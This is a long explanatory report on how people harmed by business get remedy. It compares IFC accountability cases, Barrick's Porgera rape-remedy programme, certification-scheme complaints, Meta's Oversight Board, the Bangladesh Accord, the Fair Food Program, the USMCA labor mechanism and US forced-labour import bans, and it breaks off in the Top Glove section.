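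When CAO staff finally visited in March 2025, they saw serious coastal erosion near the plant's cooling-water outlet and coal dust in the surrounding area. Residents described smaller catches and salty drinking water. The CAO thought most of their problems probably came from the whole industrial zone, which includes another large coal plant and a major port, but that the IFC's project had likely caused some of them. It called the process "unsatisfactory" for the complainants but closed the case because, with the loan repaid, it saw little chance that the IFC would do more.

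Yet the IFC had kept doing business with the Tata group. Counterview (2025) reported that it financed a bond for Tata Cleantech Capital in 2023 and supported Tata Housing projects in 2024. These companies are legally separate from the plant's owner, so the IFC could not have enforced the old loan terms through them. But it could have raised Mundra before agreeing to new deals.

### Bridge International Academies

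In 2013 and 2016, the IFC invested $13.5 million in the parent company of Bridge International Academies, Africa's largest chain of low-cost private schools. In February 2020, CAO investigators were in Kenya working on a different complaint against the schools when people in Nairobi told them that two Bridge teachers had sexually abused 15 children. The CAO's head opened a new case without waiting for a complaint.

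Access to the lender's files mattered a great deal in this case. The 2023 investigation report identified 23 incidents of child sexual abuse that the IFC had known about. All but one took place while the IFC was supposed to be supervising the investment. The IFC had sold its direct stake in March 2022, before the report.

The CAO recommended that the IFC work with Bridge to set up a claims process for survivors, with financial compensation "as appropriate". Urgewald, a German campaign group, says the board sent management's first plan back for revision. The version the board approved in March 2024 offered services such as counselling and health care to any survivor of child sexual abuse in the Kenyan counties where Bridge had worked. Survivors could get money for costs like transport and wages lost while using the services, but not for the abuse itself. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga,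 told staff in an email that he was sorry for the children's trauma. Neither his email nor the plan mentioned compensation, according to Devex's *World Bank's Banga apologizes to kids sexually abused at Bridge schools*.

The IFC told The Intercept (2024) that it had never paid no-fault compensation to survivors of sexual abuse on any project. A World Bank task force had endorsed such payments in 2017, after the abuse in Uganda. The IFC's advisory committee of child protection experts also recommended them, and most members thought that Bridge survivors should have priority. The IFC refused, arguing that it should not discriminate between survivors, that the programme was a public good, and that the IFC did not guarantee a project's social outcomes.

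The point about discrimination has some merit, because a girl abused by a teacher at a state school needs counselling just as much as one abused at Bridge. But it addresses need, whereas the committee was talking about responsibility. Cost cannot be the whole explanation either, because the IFC has budgeted $12 million for the programme's first three years, nearly as much as it invested in Bridge. The IFC is probably more worried about the precedent. It has around 2,000 active investments, and if it compensated Bridge survivors, people harmed by other investments would have a reason to ask for the same.

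The programme had not begun when the CAO wrote its *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) in July, though the IFC had planned to start it in May. Four women who had complained in 2023 about abuse by a teacher have been able to get interim support since spring 2025. At first they reached a different counsellor each time they rang the helpline. When they asked for help earning a living, the provider told some of them to write business plans, offered little guidance, and then gave no feedback for over three months. Three of them attended a one-day financial course and received grants of about $309 each. The fourth had left her studies to support her family and could not get time off work, so she missed the course and the grant. The CAO rated the support "Not Effective", although by then it had improved and a new provider had promised to pay for the women's further education.

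### Who has to pay?

The CAO proved fault in both cases, but nobody had to pay compensation. The loan agreement doesn't help villagers because it is a contract between the bank and the company. Normally only the bank can enforce it, and the company can end it by repaying the loan. The IFC's managers write the response to an investigation of their own conduct, and the board that judges their plan is also responsible for the IFC's money. The IFC's legal immunity makes it hard for complainants to go to court instead. The Inspection Panel has the same weakness. It traced harm from a road project in Bolivia to management's failure to follow Bank policy, but the communities still report no redress, according to the Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*.

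In 2020 an external review advised the IFC to adopt a framework for remedial action. The IFC published a draft in 2023, which critics thought far too weak. OHCHR commented in *IFC/MIGA draft Approach to Remedial Action* (2023) that the gap in remedy was significant and that many of the proposals looked routine or were already under way. EarthRights (2023), whose lawyers had represented the Mundra villagers, argued that nobody would take the policy seriously until the IFC did something for the villagers. A coalition of 44 groups argued in a *Joint CSO Statement on IFC Approach to Remedial Action* that the IFC should not fund development projects at all if it could not guarantee remedy.

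The board approved a three-year interim version in April 2025. It covers preventing harm, preparing for it, giving people access to remedy, and contributing to remedial action. The IFC (2025) chose to focus its contribution to remedial action on "enabling activities", which support remedial work by its clients and others, because paying for remedies directly would carry operational, legal and financial risks. It did not rule out other options.

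Some critics welcomed the change. An Inter Press Service article argued that the IFC "no longer denies responsibility", and civil society groups applauded it for adopting a framework at all. The Bank Information Center's *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* was more cautious because the IFC had not yet shown how it would apply the framework. The framework allows the IFC to contribute to a remedy but gives complainants no right to one. In November 2025, seven months after the board approved the framework, the IFC was still defending its refusal to compensate the Bridge survivors.

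Since then the CAO has become less secure. It had found that the IFC broke its own policies by investing in six Cambodian microfinance lenders whose practices had led borrowers to lose land and livelihoods. In June 2026 the board overruled the CAO, reasoning that the IFC's sustainability rules did not govern microfinance, and barred it from handling other microfinance complaints. *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (2026), a TriplePundit article by Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson, who work for complainants' advocates, described the decision as unprecedented. Janine Ferretti, the CAO's head, resigned.

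The same month, the World Bank Group's boards approved a merger of the CAO, the Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service into a single office (World Bank, 2026). The new office's rules will matter as much as its independence. The Panel accepts complaints before the board has approved a project, when the design is still easy to change, and for up to 15 months after the project closes, while the CAO has stronger powers to monitor what happens after a finding. The Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve* urged the Bank to keep the stronger features of each. By July the Bank had still not written the policy that would determine whether it does, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

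## Do companies' own complaint channels help the people harmed?

The advantage of complaining directly to a company, rather than to its lender, is that the company can remedy the harm itself. A factory manager, for example, can give a dismissed worker her job back the same day. The disadvantage is that the company also decides whether it did anything wrong.

### Why companies run them

A complaint channel can alert managers to a problem while it is still cheap to fix, for example when several people call about the same supervisor or about dust from the same road. The UN Guiding Principles treat early warning and settling grievances before they grow as main purposes of these channels. A private settlement usually costs less than a lawsuit and keeps the facts out of court. If the complainant signs away the right to sue, the company can close the matter for good. More recently, companies have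 had to show regulators and customers that they have a channel. Oxfam (2026), in a briefing for businesses, judged that many of these systems exist mainly for compliance and are ineffective at delivering remedy.

A company that runs its own complaint channel can write the procedure, choose who decides the case and set the compensation, none of which a defendant can do in court. It may also pay the complainant's lawyer. This control can affect the result even when managers are honest, because each generous award makes the next one more expensive and an admission of fault could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

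*Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Harrison and Wielga, 2023) says that most companies' own complaint channels disclose too little to be studied, and that the few with enough public information had generally produced very disappointing results. The Canadian mining company Barrick Gold ran one of the better documented channels, in Papua New Guinea. It dealt with rape, one of the most serious harms a company channel has tried to remedy.

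### Barrick's programme at the Porgera mine

Barrick took over the Porgera gold mine, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, in 2006. Waste dumps had spread over land that local people used to farm, and many residents searched the mine's property for scraps of gold. Security guards, sometimes in groups of five or more, raped women they caught there. In 2008 Barrick's chief executive wrote to local leaders that the leaders themselves knew the allegations of gang rape were untrue, according to a case history by EarthRights International, whose lawyers later represented some of the women. Two years later Barrick commissioned an internal investigation. The company called the results "disturbing" and dismissed some employees.

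Barrick opened its remedy programme in October 2012. Knuckey and Giannini (2015), in *Righting Wrongs?*, reviewed it for the human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard law schools, which had carried out more than 130 interviews about the mine since 2011. A claim went through four steps:

1. The woman gave a statement at an office in Porgera, which usually opened for two weeks at a time.
2. Staff of an Australian contractor that Barrick had hired checked whether the claim was within the programme's scope and seemed genuine.
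3. A former chief magistrate of Papua New Guinea decided the claim. A woman he turned down could appeal to a panel.
4. The programme offered her a package. To accept it, she had to sign a waiver giving up any civil claim over the assault against Barrick or the mine, in any country.

The programme covered only sexual violence by the mine's current or former employees, normally between 1990 and 2010. It offered nothing to people whom guards had beaten or shot, or to the families of those they had killed. After May 2013 it considered new claims only case by case. To protect the women's privacy, staff relied on word of mouth to tell them about the programme, so some eligible women probably did not hear about it in time. By June 2015 women had filed 253 claims, the programme had accepted 137 as eligible, and 119 had ended in a settlement.

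At first the staff offered goods for starting a small business, such as chickens and second-hand clothes. After women and their advocates objected, most of the package became a cash payment of 15,000 kina, which the programme still called a "business grant". Counselling, medical costs and school fees made up much of the rest. Barrick said the average package was worth 23,630 kina, or about $9,250, though the clinics saw signed agreements for as little as 20,180 kina. Barrick had promised to tailor each package to the woman's needs, but most of the agreements the clinics read were identical or nearly so.

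### Eleven women with outside lawyers

Eleven women refused their packages. EarthRights prepared to sue Barrick on their behalf, and in April 2015 the company settled before any case reached court. The terms are confidential, but Knuckey and Giannini reported that many people in Porgera believed each woman had received about 200,000 kina. Women who had already signed waivers then petitioned for another 180,000 kina each. Barrick gave them 30,000 each, which brought their average package to about 53,600 kina, a little over a quarter of the rumoured settlement.

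Barrick (2015) replied to the clinics that the two groups were not in comparable situations. Women in the programme did not need proof, and the programme disregarded time limits and other legal defences the company could have raised in court. Barrick also said it had used local court awards for rape as a floor for its offers. But the programme's manual, which Barrick quoted in a footnote, described the same awards, of 20,000 to 25,000 kina, as an "upper range".

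The company had earlier treated the groups as more alike, explaining that the extra 30,000 kina would bring payments to the women in the programme broadly into line with payments to those who settled outside it. EarthRights International (2015), bound by the same confidentiality, said only that the payments were not broadly in line.

Barrick's point about proof does not explain the gap very well either, because a woman who might lose in court should, if anything, accept less to settle. The eleven probably got more because a foreign court could have awarded far more than one in Papua New Guinea, and because a public trial would have embarrassed the company. The other women could in principle also have threatened to sue abroad until they signed the waiver. The gap therefore roughly indicates how much the waiver cost them, although the 200,000 figure is hearsay and the eleven may have had stronger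 cases.

Barrick defended the waiver as an ordinary term of settlement that gave both sides certainty. The programme provided a legal adviser and would also pay for women to hire their own lawyers. Barrick also said that it asked many of the women some weeks later whether they wanted to withdraw, and that none did. But no woman used the money to hire her own lawyer, and the adviser worked from a desk in the programme's office. Knuckey and Giannini found that many women knew of no other route to compensation and felt compelled to sign. They called for Barrick to cancel the waivers. In 2013, OHCHR had advised avoiding such waivers "as far as possible", but accepted that international standards did not prohibit them.

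A company can reasonably want to avoid paying twice for the same injury. It could do this with a clause that deducts its payment from any later court award, which would leave the woman free to sue for more.

### Were the payments fair?

Barrick hired a consultancy, Enodo Rights, to review the programme. In its *Executive Summary* (2016), Enodo Rights praised the programme's design and called the payments "equitable, even generous". But it also found serious errors in how the programme had worked in practice, and said that many women ended up "disaffected, stigmatized and abused". Relatives had taken money from some of them, often by force.

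Enodo judged the payments generous by comparing them with the $60,000 that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights awarded to a woman raped by Mexican soldiers. Income per head in Mexico was about six times that in Papua New Guinea, so Enodo treated an award one sixth the size as equivalent. EarthRights International objected that this makes it cheaper to rape poor women. It instead compared what the money could buy, and valued a typical package at a tenth of the Mexican award. That calculation left out the extra 30,000 kina, which would raise the share to about a quarter.

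EarthRights has the stronger argument, because pain and trauma, unlike lost wages, do not depend on what a person earns. Neither side was neutral, since Barrick chose and paid Enodo, and one of the clinics' authors had co-founded EarthRights. Enodo and the clinics still agreed that relatives took women's money, which makes that finding more credible. They disagreed about the cause. Enodo partly blamed campaigners who had publicised the programme and pressed for cash. EarthRights answered that the women had wanted cash, and that the programme could have done more to protect them, for example by helping them move away.

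### Complaints to certification and industry schemes

A scheme with many members should be more independent than a single company's channel. In certification and industry schemes, companies usually agree on standards with NGOs or unions, and people can complain when a member or its supplier breaks them. Harrison and Wielga found 26 international schemes with a complaint process, 20 of which published nothing about the complaints they had received.

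The table covers the other six, with complaints up to various dates in 2020 and 2021. The last column counts cases where the scheme upheld the complaint and reported that the complainant received something of substance. It leaves out settlements because their terms are mostly secret.

| Scheme | Who is accused | Human rights complaints | Average months to close | Decided by the scheme | Some remedy reported |
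| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil | Member | 39 | 22.4 | 27 | 1 |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Member | 8 | 17.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Bonsucro (sugar) | Member | 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair Labor Association (clothing) | Member's supplier | 66 | 8.4 | 41 | 17 |
| Fair Wear Foundation (clothing) | Member's supplier | 433 | 6.9 | 362 | 206 |
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing) | Member's supplier | 2,027 | Not published | 711 | 410 |

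The three clothing schemes reported a remedy in 41% to 58% of the cases they decided. The other three reported one remedy in total. Harrison and Wielga explain the difference by who is accused. A factory that depends on a brand's orders has to listen when the brand asks it to pay its workers. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord had also signed a binding contract. When the accused is a member of the scheme, the strongest sanction is expulsion, and an expelled company has no duty to the scheme to provide a remedy.

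The Forest Stewardship Council expelled the company in all six cases that complainants won. It later readmitted one after the company changed its practices and made some effort to atone. Complainants won eleven cases at the palm oil roundtable. In two of these the company quit, and in two more it sold the disputed plantation to a non-member. The roundtable suspended two other companies. Four of the winning complainants were still waiting for a remedy. One of their cases, from Liberia, began in 2012. The roundtable found in 2016 that the company had expanded onto community land without consent, but the company had still done nothing to put it right.

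The subject of the complaints may also matter. The clothing schemes mostly receive complaints about wages and dismissals, while the other three mostly receive complaints about land, which is harder to give back than a week's pay. The figures can't separate this explanation from the one about power, but the companies that left show that power is at least part of the reason.

The palm oil roundtable scores among the best schemes on the UN's Principle 31 criteria for complaint mechanisms, yet it reported only one remedy in more than ten years. In that case, a company agreed to stay off a Liberian community's land, and the villagers later accused the company of trying to get around the agreement.

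Even in the clothing schemes, the reported remedies were often partial. Harrison and Wielga reached complainants in 11 of the Fair Labor Association's 17 cases. All had received something, but usually not compensation for their months without wages. When a Guatemalan factory closed, it reportedly paid its workers less than a tenth of what it owed them. Gap and Hanesbrands, which had bought clothes from the factory, later added enough to bring the total to nearly half of what the workers were owed.

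### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the best-known complaint body in the technology industry. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, has heard appeals from users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up. In the Board's charter, Meta agreed to be bound by the Board's ruling on a post unless carrying it out would break the law.

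The Board chooses which cases to hear and takes only a tiny fraction of the appeals users send in. It looks for disputes that raise a wider question, so a shopkeeper whose advertisement was removed by mistake is unlikely to get a ruling. A user who wins gets the post restored or taken down, but no money.

The Board probably has more influence through its recommendations on Meta's policies. Meta has to answer these recommendations publicly but can refuse them. It had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the share implemented at about 75%. That is high for non-binding advice, but the figure gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a rule that costs Meta revenue.

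Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decide not to add more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. In May, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028 and would keep referring cases. Members will decide those cases knowing that Meta has not settled whether the Board will continue after 2028.

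One option is for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* mentions a former OpenAI researcher who cited the Board as an example of the independent governance that AI companies need. The Board has turned more towards AI, which produces a growing share of what people see on Meta's platforms. In *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, Bhattacharya quoted Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, who questioned whether the Board has the capacity and regional reach to identify harm on that scale.

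The Board is also limited by its binding power, which is to reverse decisions about what appears on a platform. The same power would help a user whom an AI developer had wrongly locked out of an account, but it would do little for a patient whose medical records an AI agent had exposed, because there is no decision to reverse and the Board cannot award damages.

### Small problems and serious harm

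Defenders of internal channels say these channels are meant for everyday grievances and can settle them far faster than a court. The clothing schemes offer some support for this. Fair Wear posts its complaint handlers' phone numbers in factories, and the handlers answer in local languages. Many of its complaints come from a single worker and concern unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. In 2025, it closed cases about four times as fast as NCPs did, on average. Nearly all the complainants Harrison and Wielga interviewed about the Fair Labor Association said they would use it again, including some who had gained little from it.

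But those workers complained to someone outside the factory, who could ask the factory's customers for help. A hotline that the factory runs itself lacks that backing. It may work just as well for a payslip mistake, which a manager can easily correct, but companies publish too little for anyone to know.

The best argument for company complaint channels in cases of serious harm is that victims may otherwise get nothing. Barrick said it had yet to find a better way to provide remedy in Porgera, and the clinics accepted that many of the women would probably have received nothing without it. The courts were weak, and the local police had committed abuses. One woman told the clinics that she had lived locked up in her nightmares and now had people to help her. The clinics also thought that Barrick's changes to its security force had reduced the violence, although no guard had been convicted by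 the time they published their review.

Knuckey and Giannini still urged companies to be extremely cautious about handling rape, torture or killings this way. Where the courts don't work, a company risks little if a woman rejects its offer, so it has little reason to offer much. They wanted survivors either to help design any such programme or to choose, jointly with the company, who runs it. They also wanted survivors to have lawyers independent of the company and of whoever runs the programme. Enodo's reviewer, Yousuf Aftab, admitted at the end of his assessment that, knowing how the programme had turned out, he was not sure he would have recommended creating it.

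## What did binding agreements and trade penalties achieve?

Barrick could decide for itself what to offer the women of Porgera. The clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord gave up some of that freedom in advance by signing a contract that trade unions could enforce against them. Large American tomato buyers have made a similar promise about the farms that supply them. The US government threatens foreign factories more directly, with higher tariffs or a ban on their goods. Under any of these arrangements, a factory or farm that ignores a complaint can lose customers.

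### The contract after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with a group of mostly European brands and retailers. It was to run for five years. The factories were not parties to it. Instead, each brand promised to make its own suppliers comply, in four steps:

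1. An independent safety inspector sends engineers to the factory. The brands and unions appoint the inspector but may not interfere with the inspections or reports.
2. The inspector gives the report to the factory's managers, the workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publishes it within six.
3. The brand requires the factory to make the repairs by fixed dates. If the factory has to close for the work, it must keep paying its workers for up to six months.
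4. If the factory refuses, the brand gives it notice, then a warning, and finally stops buying from it.

Workers could report a danger to the inspector in confidence, without waiting for an inspection. Brands also had to make their suppliers respect workers' right to stay out of a building, without losing pay, if they had good reason to think it unsafe.

The brands also had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable for their suppliers, or help in another way, such as with a loan. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year to fund the programme.

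A union that thought a brand was breaking the contract first went to a committee of three union and three company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. A worker could not start arbitration herself, because only the unions and brands had signed. The contract helped her indirectly, by giving the brands that bought from her factory a legal reason to care about its locked exits.

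Several US retailers refused to sign. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* attributes this to the role of the unions and the arbitration clause. These retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. The Alliance also inspected factories and, over five and a half years, suspended 179 of them from all its members' supply chains.

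### Repairs and complaints

A second version of the Accord took effect in 2018, and in June 2020 a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RMG stands for ready-made garments), took over the inspections and complaints. Factory owners help to govern the council, whereas the 2013 contract had given them seats only on an advisory board. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, pointed out that the council cannot legally force a brand to leave a factory that makes no progress. The International Accord, which replaced the Bangladesh contract in 2021, now requires brands to leave such factories. Brands and unions renewed it in 2023, and it also covers Pakistan. By September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, the most of any version, according to its secretariat.

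The Bangladesh part had 248 signatory brands at the end of that month and covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives these repair rates for 30 June. The last column includes repairs the council has already verified.

| Type of hazard | Council has verified the repair | Factory reports the repair as done |
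| --- | --- | --- |
| All fire, electrical and structural hazards | 81% | 88% |
| Electrical | 92% | 95% |
| Structural | 74% | 78% |
| Escape routes | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers | 13% | 73% |

The 81% average makes the programme look more successful than it is, because factories are furthest behind on the alarms and sprinklers that matter most in a fire. These systems probably cost much more than rewiring. The boiler figure is less worrying than it looks, because the council started routine follow-up inspections of boilers only in June 2025, and the verified rate for boilers nearly doubled from 7% at the end of March. Of the 641 boilers with critical defects, factories had repaired 51%, temporarily shut down 36% and permanently shut down 13%.

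The June repair rate and the overall rate of 80% that FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reported in November 2017 cover different hazards, so comparing them doesn't show whether progress has stalled. Follow-up inspections keep finding new hazards, which make up 60,413 of the 156,325 in the June total, so a factory can fix everything on its first list and still be at 80% a few years later. Factories also join and leave, and the method of calculation changed in January 2026.

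The number of complaints grew much faster. The programme had resolved 208 by November 2017. By November 2025 workers had filed more than 4,000, according to an update collected with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). Some workers got their jobs back, and others received maternity pay or compensation for an injury or a death in the family. The update does not give the number of workers who received a remedy. In Harrison and Wielga's earlier count, more than half of the complaints the programme had decided led to some remedy.

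Many workers also complained about matters the scheme could not handle, such as unpaid wages and severance. The brands and unions agreed to cover these complaints from November 2025, but by February 2026 the expansion was on hold until the council's board could phase it in.

### Two brands before an arbitrator

The unions have used the arbitration clause against two brands, both in 2016, and the tribunal kept the brands' names secret. In September 2017 it ruled that it had the power to hear both cases. Both brands settled within five months, before a hearing planned for March 2018. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, after the brands had carried out their side of the settlements. The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken the contract.

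The terms of the first settlement are not public. The second was worth $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). When the unions filed that case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and each still had at least one high-risk hazard. The brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on supply chains.

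That comes to about $13,000 per factory, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a sprinkler system. The case may have done more good while it was running. In the year after the unions filed, one supplier went from completing about 50% of its repairs to more than 90%, although many others stayed near 50%. None of the money compensated workers for having worked in dangerous buildings, because the unions were enforcing a duty to repair. Claims like these are also expensive to bring, although the unions' law firm, Covington & Burling, worked for free.

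There were only two cases in 13 years, but the threat of arbitration probably also influences brands that never face a claim. A brand that has seen another pay $2.3 million has a reason to press its slowest suppliers. No study has measured the size of this effect.

### Did workers end up better off?

The best experiment on safety in Bangladeshi factories tested the programme of the Alliance, the Accord's rival. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but many committees existed only on paper. In 2017 and 2018 Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce this law at 41 randomly chosen factories, while another 43 waited until the study ended. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people. At each of the 41, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved an action plan and checked for six months that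 the committee was carrying it out. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence of this moved closer to losing all its Alliance customers.

Boudreau found that compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16, enough to move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile on that index. In the 62 factories that had clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Wages and employment did not measurably change. The gains came mostly in better-managed factories, and workers in the badly managed ones reported lower job satisfaction. A few months after the intensive checks ended, factories were still complying better, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

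All 84 factories were already subject to the Alliance's building inspections, so the trial couldn't measure what inspections and repairs achieved. It also couldn't measure an effect on deaths, since no one died at these factories during the study. It does show that buyers can get suppliers to obey a safety law that the government barely enforces.

The Alliance managed this without a contract with unions or an arbitration clause, which is evidence against crediting those two features with everything the Accord achieved. But all 29 buyers in the trial were willing to enforce the law. The Accord's arbitration clause exists for brands that stop being willing, so the trial could not test its effect.

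Studies of the whole industry disagree about wages. In *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare garment workers with other workers before and after Rana Plaza, both inside and outside the districts with most of the export factories. They found that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%.

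Three years earlier, the same economists had reached a different result on wages with the same survey. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries in which wages and conditions had followed similar trends before the collapse. Conditions again improved, by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose by 20% in 2013 but by 2016 were 20–25% lower than the comparison implied. If changing the comparison group can turn a wage loss into a gain, the data probably cannot show what happened to pay. The improvement in conditions is much safer to rely on because it appears in both papers.

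Neither version separates the Accord's effect from the effects of other changes. The government raised the garment industry's minimum wage in December 2013, the Alliance was inspecting factories at the same time, and retailers became warier of small subcontractors.

The effect on jobs is just as disputed. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, estimated that by 2016 Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories and 28.3% fewer garment jobs than it would have had without the disaster and the activism that followed. Bossavie and colleagues (2020), however, found no noticeable fall in total garment employment. These findings can both be true because the industry had been growing by about 15% a year since the early 1980s, so employment that levelled off would be far below a forecast of continued growth. On that reading, few people lost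 existing jobs, but many who would have found factory work did not. Some of the shortfall may also be due to the collapse itself, which gave buyers a reason to place orders elsewhere regardless of what the Accord required.

The 2020 paper reports that factories financed most of the repairs themselves while buyers pushed for lower prices. Some factories raised their workers' production targets to recover the money, and others closed. The contract had required brands to make the repairs affordable, so the objection that suppliers bore most of the cost is partly a complaint that brands did not honor the contract. The unions made the same complaint in the $2.3 million arbitration.

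### A hotline for farmworkers

The Fair Food Program began on Florida's tomato farms after years of campaigning by the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation. It deals with the cost to suppliers more directly than the Accord does. Buyers such as Walmart and McDonald's pay a premium for the tomatoes, and part of it reaches the workers as extra pay.

Investigators from the independent Fair Food Standards Council answer the programme's 24-hour hotline. If a picker reports that a crew leader is withholding wages, the council investigates and tells the farm what to correct. A farm that refuses can lose its place in the programme. It then cannot sell to participating buyers until it makes the corrections and passes a re-entry audit, according to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers.

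A farm owner who doesn't pay the picker what she is owed loses some of the largest customers for the crop, so the council doesn't need a court to give the owner a financial reason to pay. The threat is weaker when participating buyers account for less of the farm's sales, and a farm that sells mainly to other customers can ignore it. Most of the published evidence on results comes from the programme itself, and none of it is comparable to Boudreau's trial.

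### Complaints under a trade agreement

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, lets workers in Mexico use the American market as leverage against a single factory. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism protects the right to form a union and bargain collectively. Anyone with an interest can petition the US government, and the process then has deadlines:

1. US officials have 30 days to review the petition.
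2. If they find credible evidence, they ask Mexico to investigate, which it should finish within 45 days. Meanwhile the US can stop finalising the duties on the factory's goods, so importers do not know what they will owe.
3. If Mexico confirms the violation, the two governments have ten days to agree on a remedy.
4. If they cannot agree, a panel can decide the case. The US can then remove the factory's tariff benefits or, for repeat offenders, keep its goods out.

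In theory, a worker could have a remedy plan in about three months, but in practice it takes longer. Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes four petitions filed between October 2024 and July 2025 that led to agreed plans in February 2026, roughly 6 to 15 months later. That is still much faster than the NCPs' average of 29 months, although the factory still has to carry out the plan once it is agreed.

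Workers have received money this way. In one of the first cases, an employer paid severance and six months' back pay to at least 154 dismissed workers. The back pay came to more than $600,000, or nearly $4,000 each, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR 2024), which runs the process with the Labor Department. Other cases are small. USTR's *United States and Mexico Announce Course of Remediation at Akwel Juárez México* describes a plan that let nine workers choose between reinstatement with back pay and full severance.

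By the end of 2024, the US had used the mechanism 31 times. Opportimes (2025), a Mexican business news site, reported that this had produced more than $6 million in back wages and benefits and "concrete gains" for over 43,000 workers. The money averages about $140 per worker, so most of them must have gained something else, such as a fair union election. An election may be worth more than back pay over time if the new union negotiates higher wages, but the total does not show how often that happened.

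There had been 37 USMCA labor cases at 36 factories and other sites by June 2025, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, which has filed petitions itself, said the mechanism had "some impact in some places" but had not changed the situation of Mexican workers generally. So few cases were unlikely to do that in a country with tens of millions of workers.

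Critics also see protectionism in the mechanism's design. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) notes that the mechanism is aimed at Mexico and that the United States and Canada are not subject to it. American unions that petition on behalf of Mexican workers also compete with them for jobs. Opportimes (2026) reported that remarks by the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had been read as a hint that the mechanism had become a tool of industrial and trade policy. Business groups want clearer procedures and more opportunity to take part, while unions want the mechanism to cover more rights.

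The objection is right that the rules are one-sided. But a worker in Matamoros who gets nine months' pay is no worse off because someone in Ohio also benefits. The motive matters more for the cases nobody brings. If the US government is protecting its own industry, it has little reason to take up a complaint about a factory that does not compete with American ones. Mexico can also defend itself, and in April 2024 it won the first case to reach a panel, over the San Martín mine in Zacatecas, as Kagan (2024) explains in *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision*.

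The mechanism's future is uncertain. At the joint review of the agreement on 1 July 2026, the Trump administration declined to renew it in its current form, the policy news site Legis1 reported. The agreement stays in force, with further reviews each year. US officials were still using the mechanism six weeks later, when they closed a case at a car-parts plant in León after the company adopted new rules on union rights, according to USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026). The mechanism had been on the formal negotiating agenda since late July, but its legal rules had not changed by October, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker for trade compliance staff.

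### Import bans and the Top Glove workers

A 1930 US law bans imports made with forced labour. It had little effect until 2016, when Congress removed an exception for goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Anyone can now send evidence to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the evidence reasonably indicates forced labour, CBP can detain the goods at the port without first proving the case in court. The importer can ship the goods to another country or try to show that they were made without forced labour.

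In July 2020, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began detaining goods from two subsidiaries of Top Glove, a Malaysian company that was then the world's largest maker of rubber gloves. Many of Top Glove's workers came from Bangladesh and Nepal and had paid recruitment agents large fees for their jobs. Workers who owe money for a job can't easily leave it, so labour inspectors treat such debts as a sign of forced labour. Top Glove had barred the fees for new recruits from 2019 but had not repaid workers who had already paid them.

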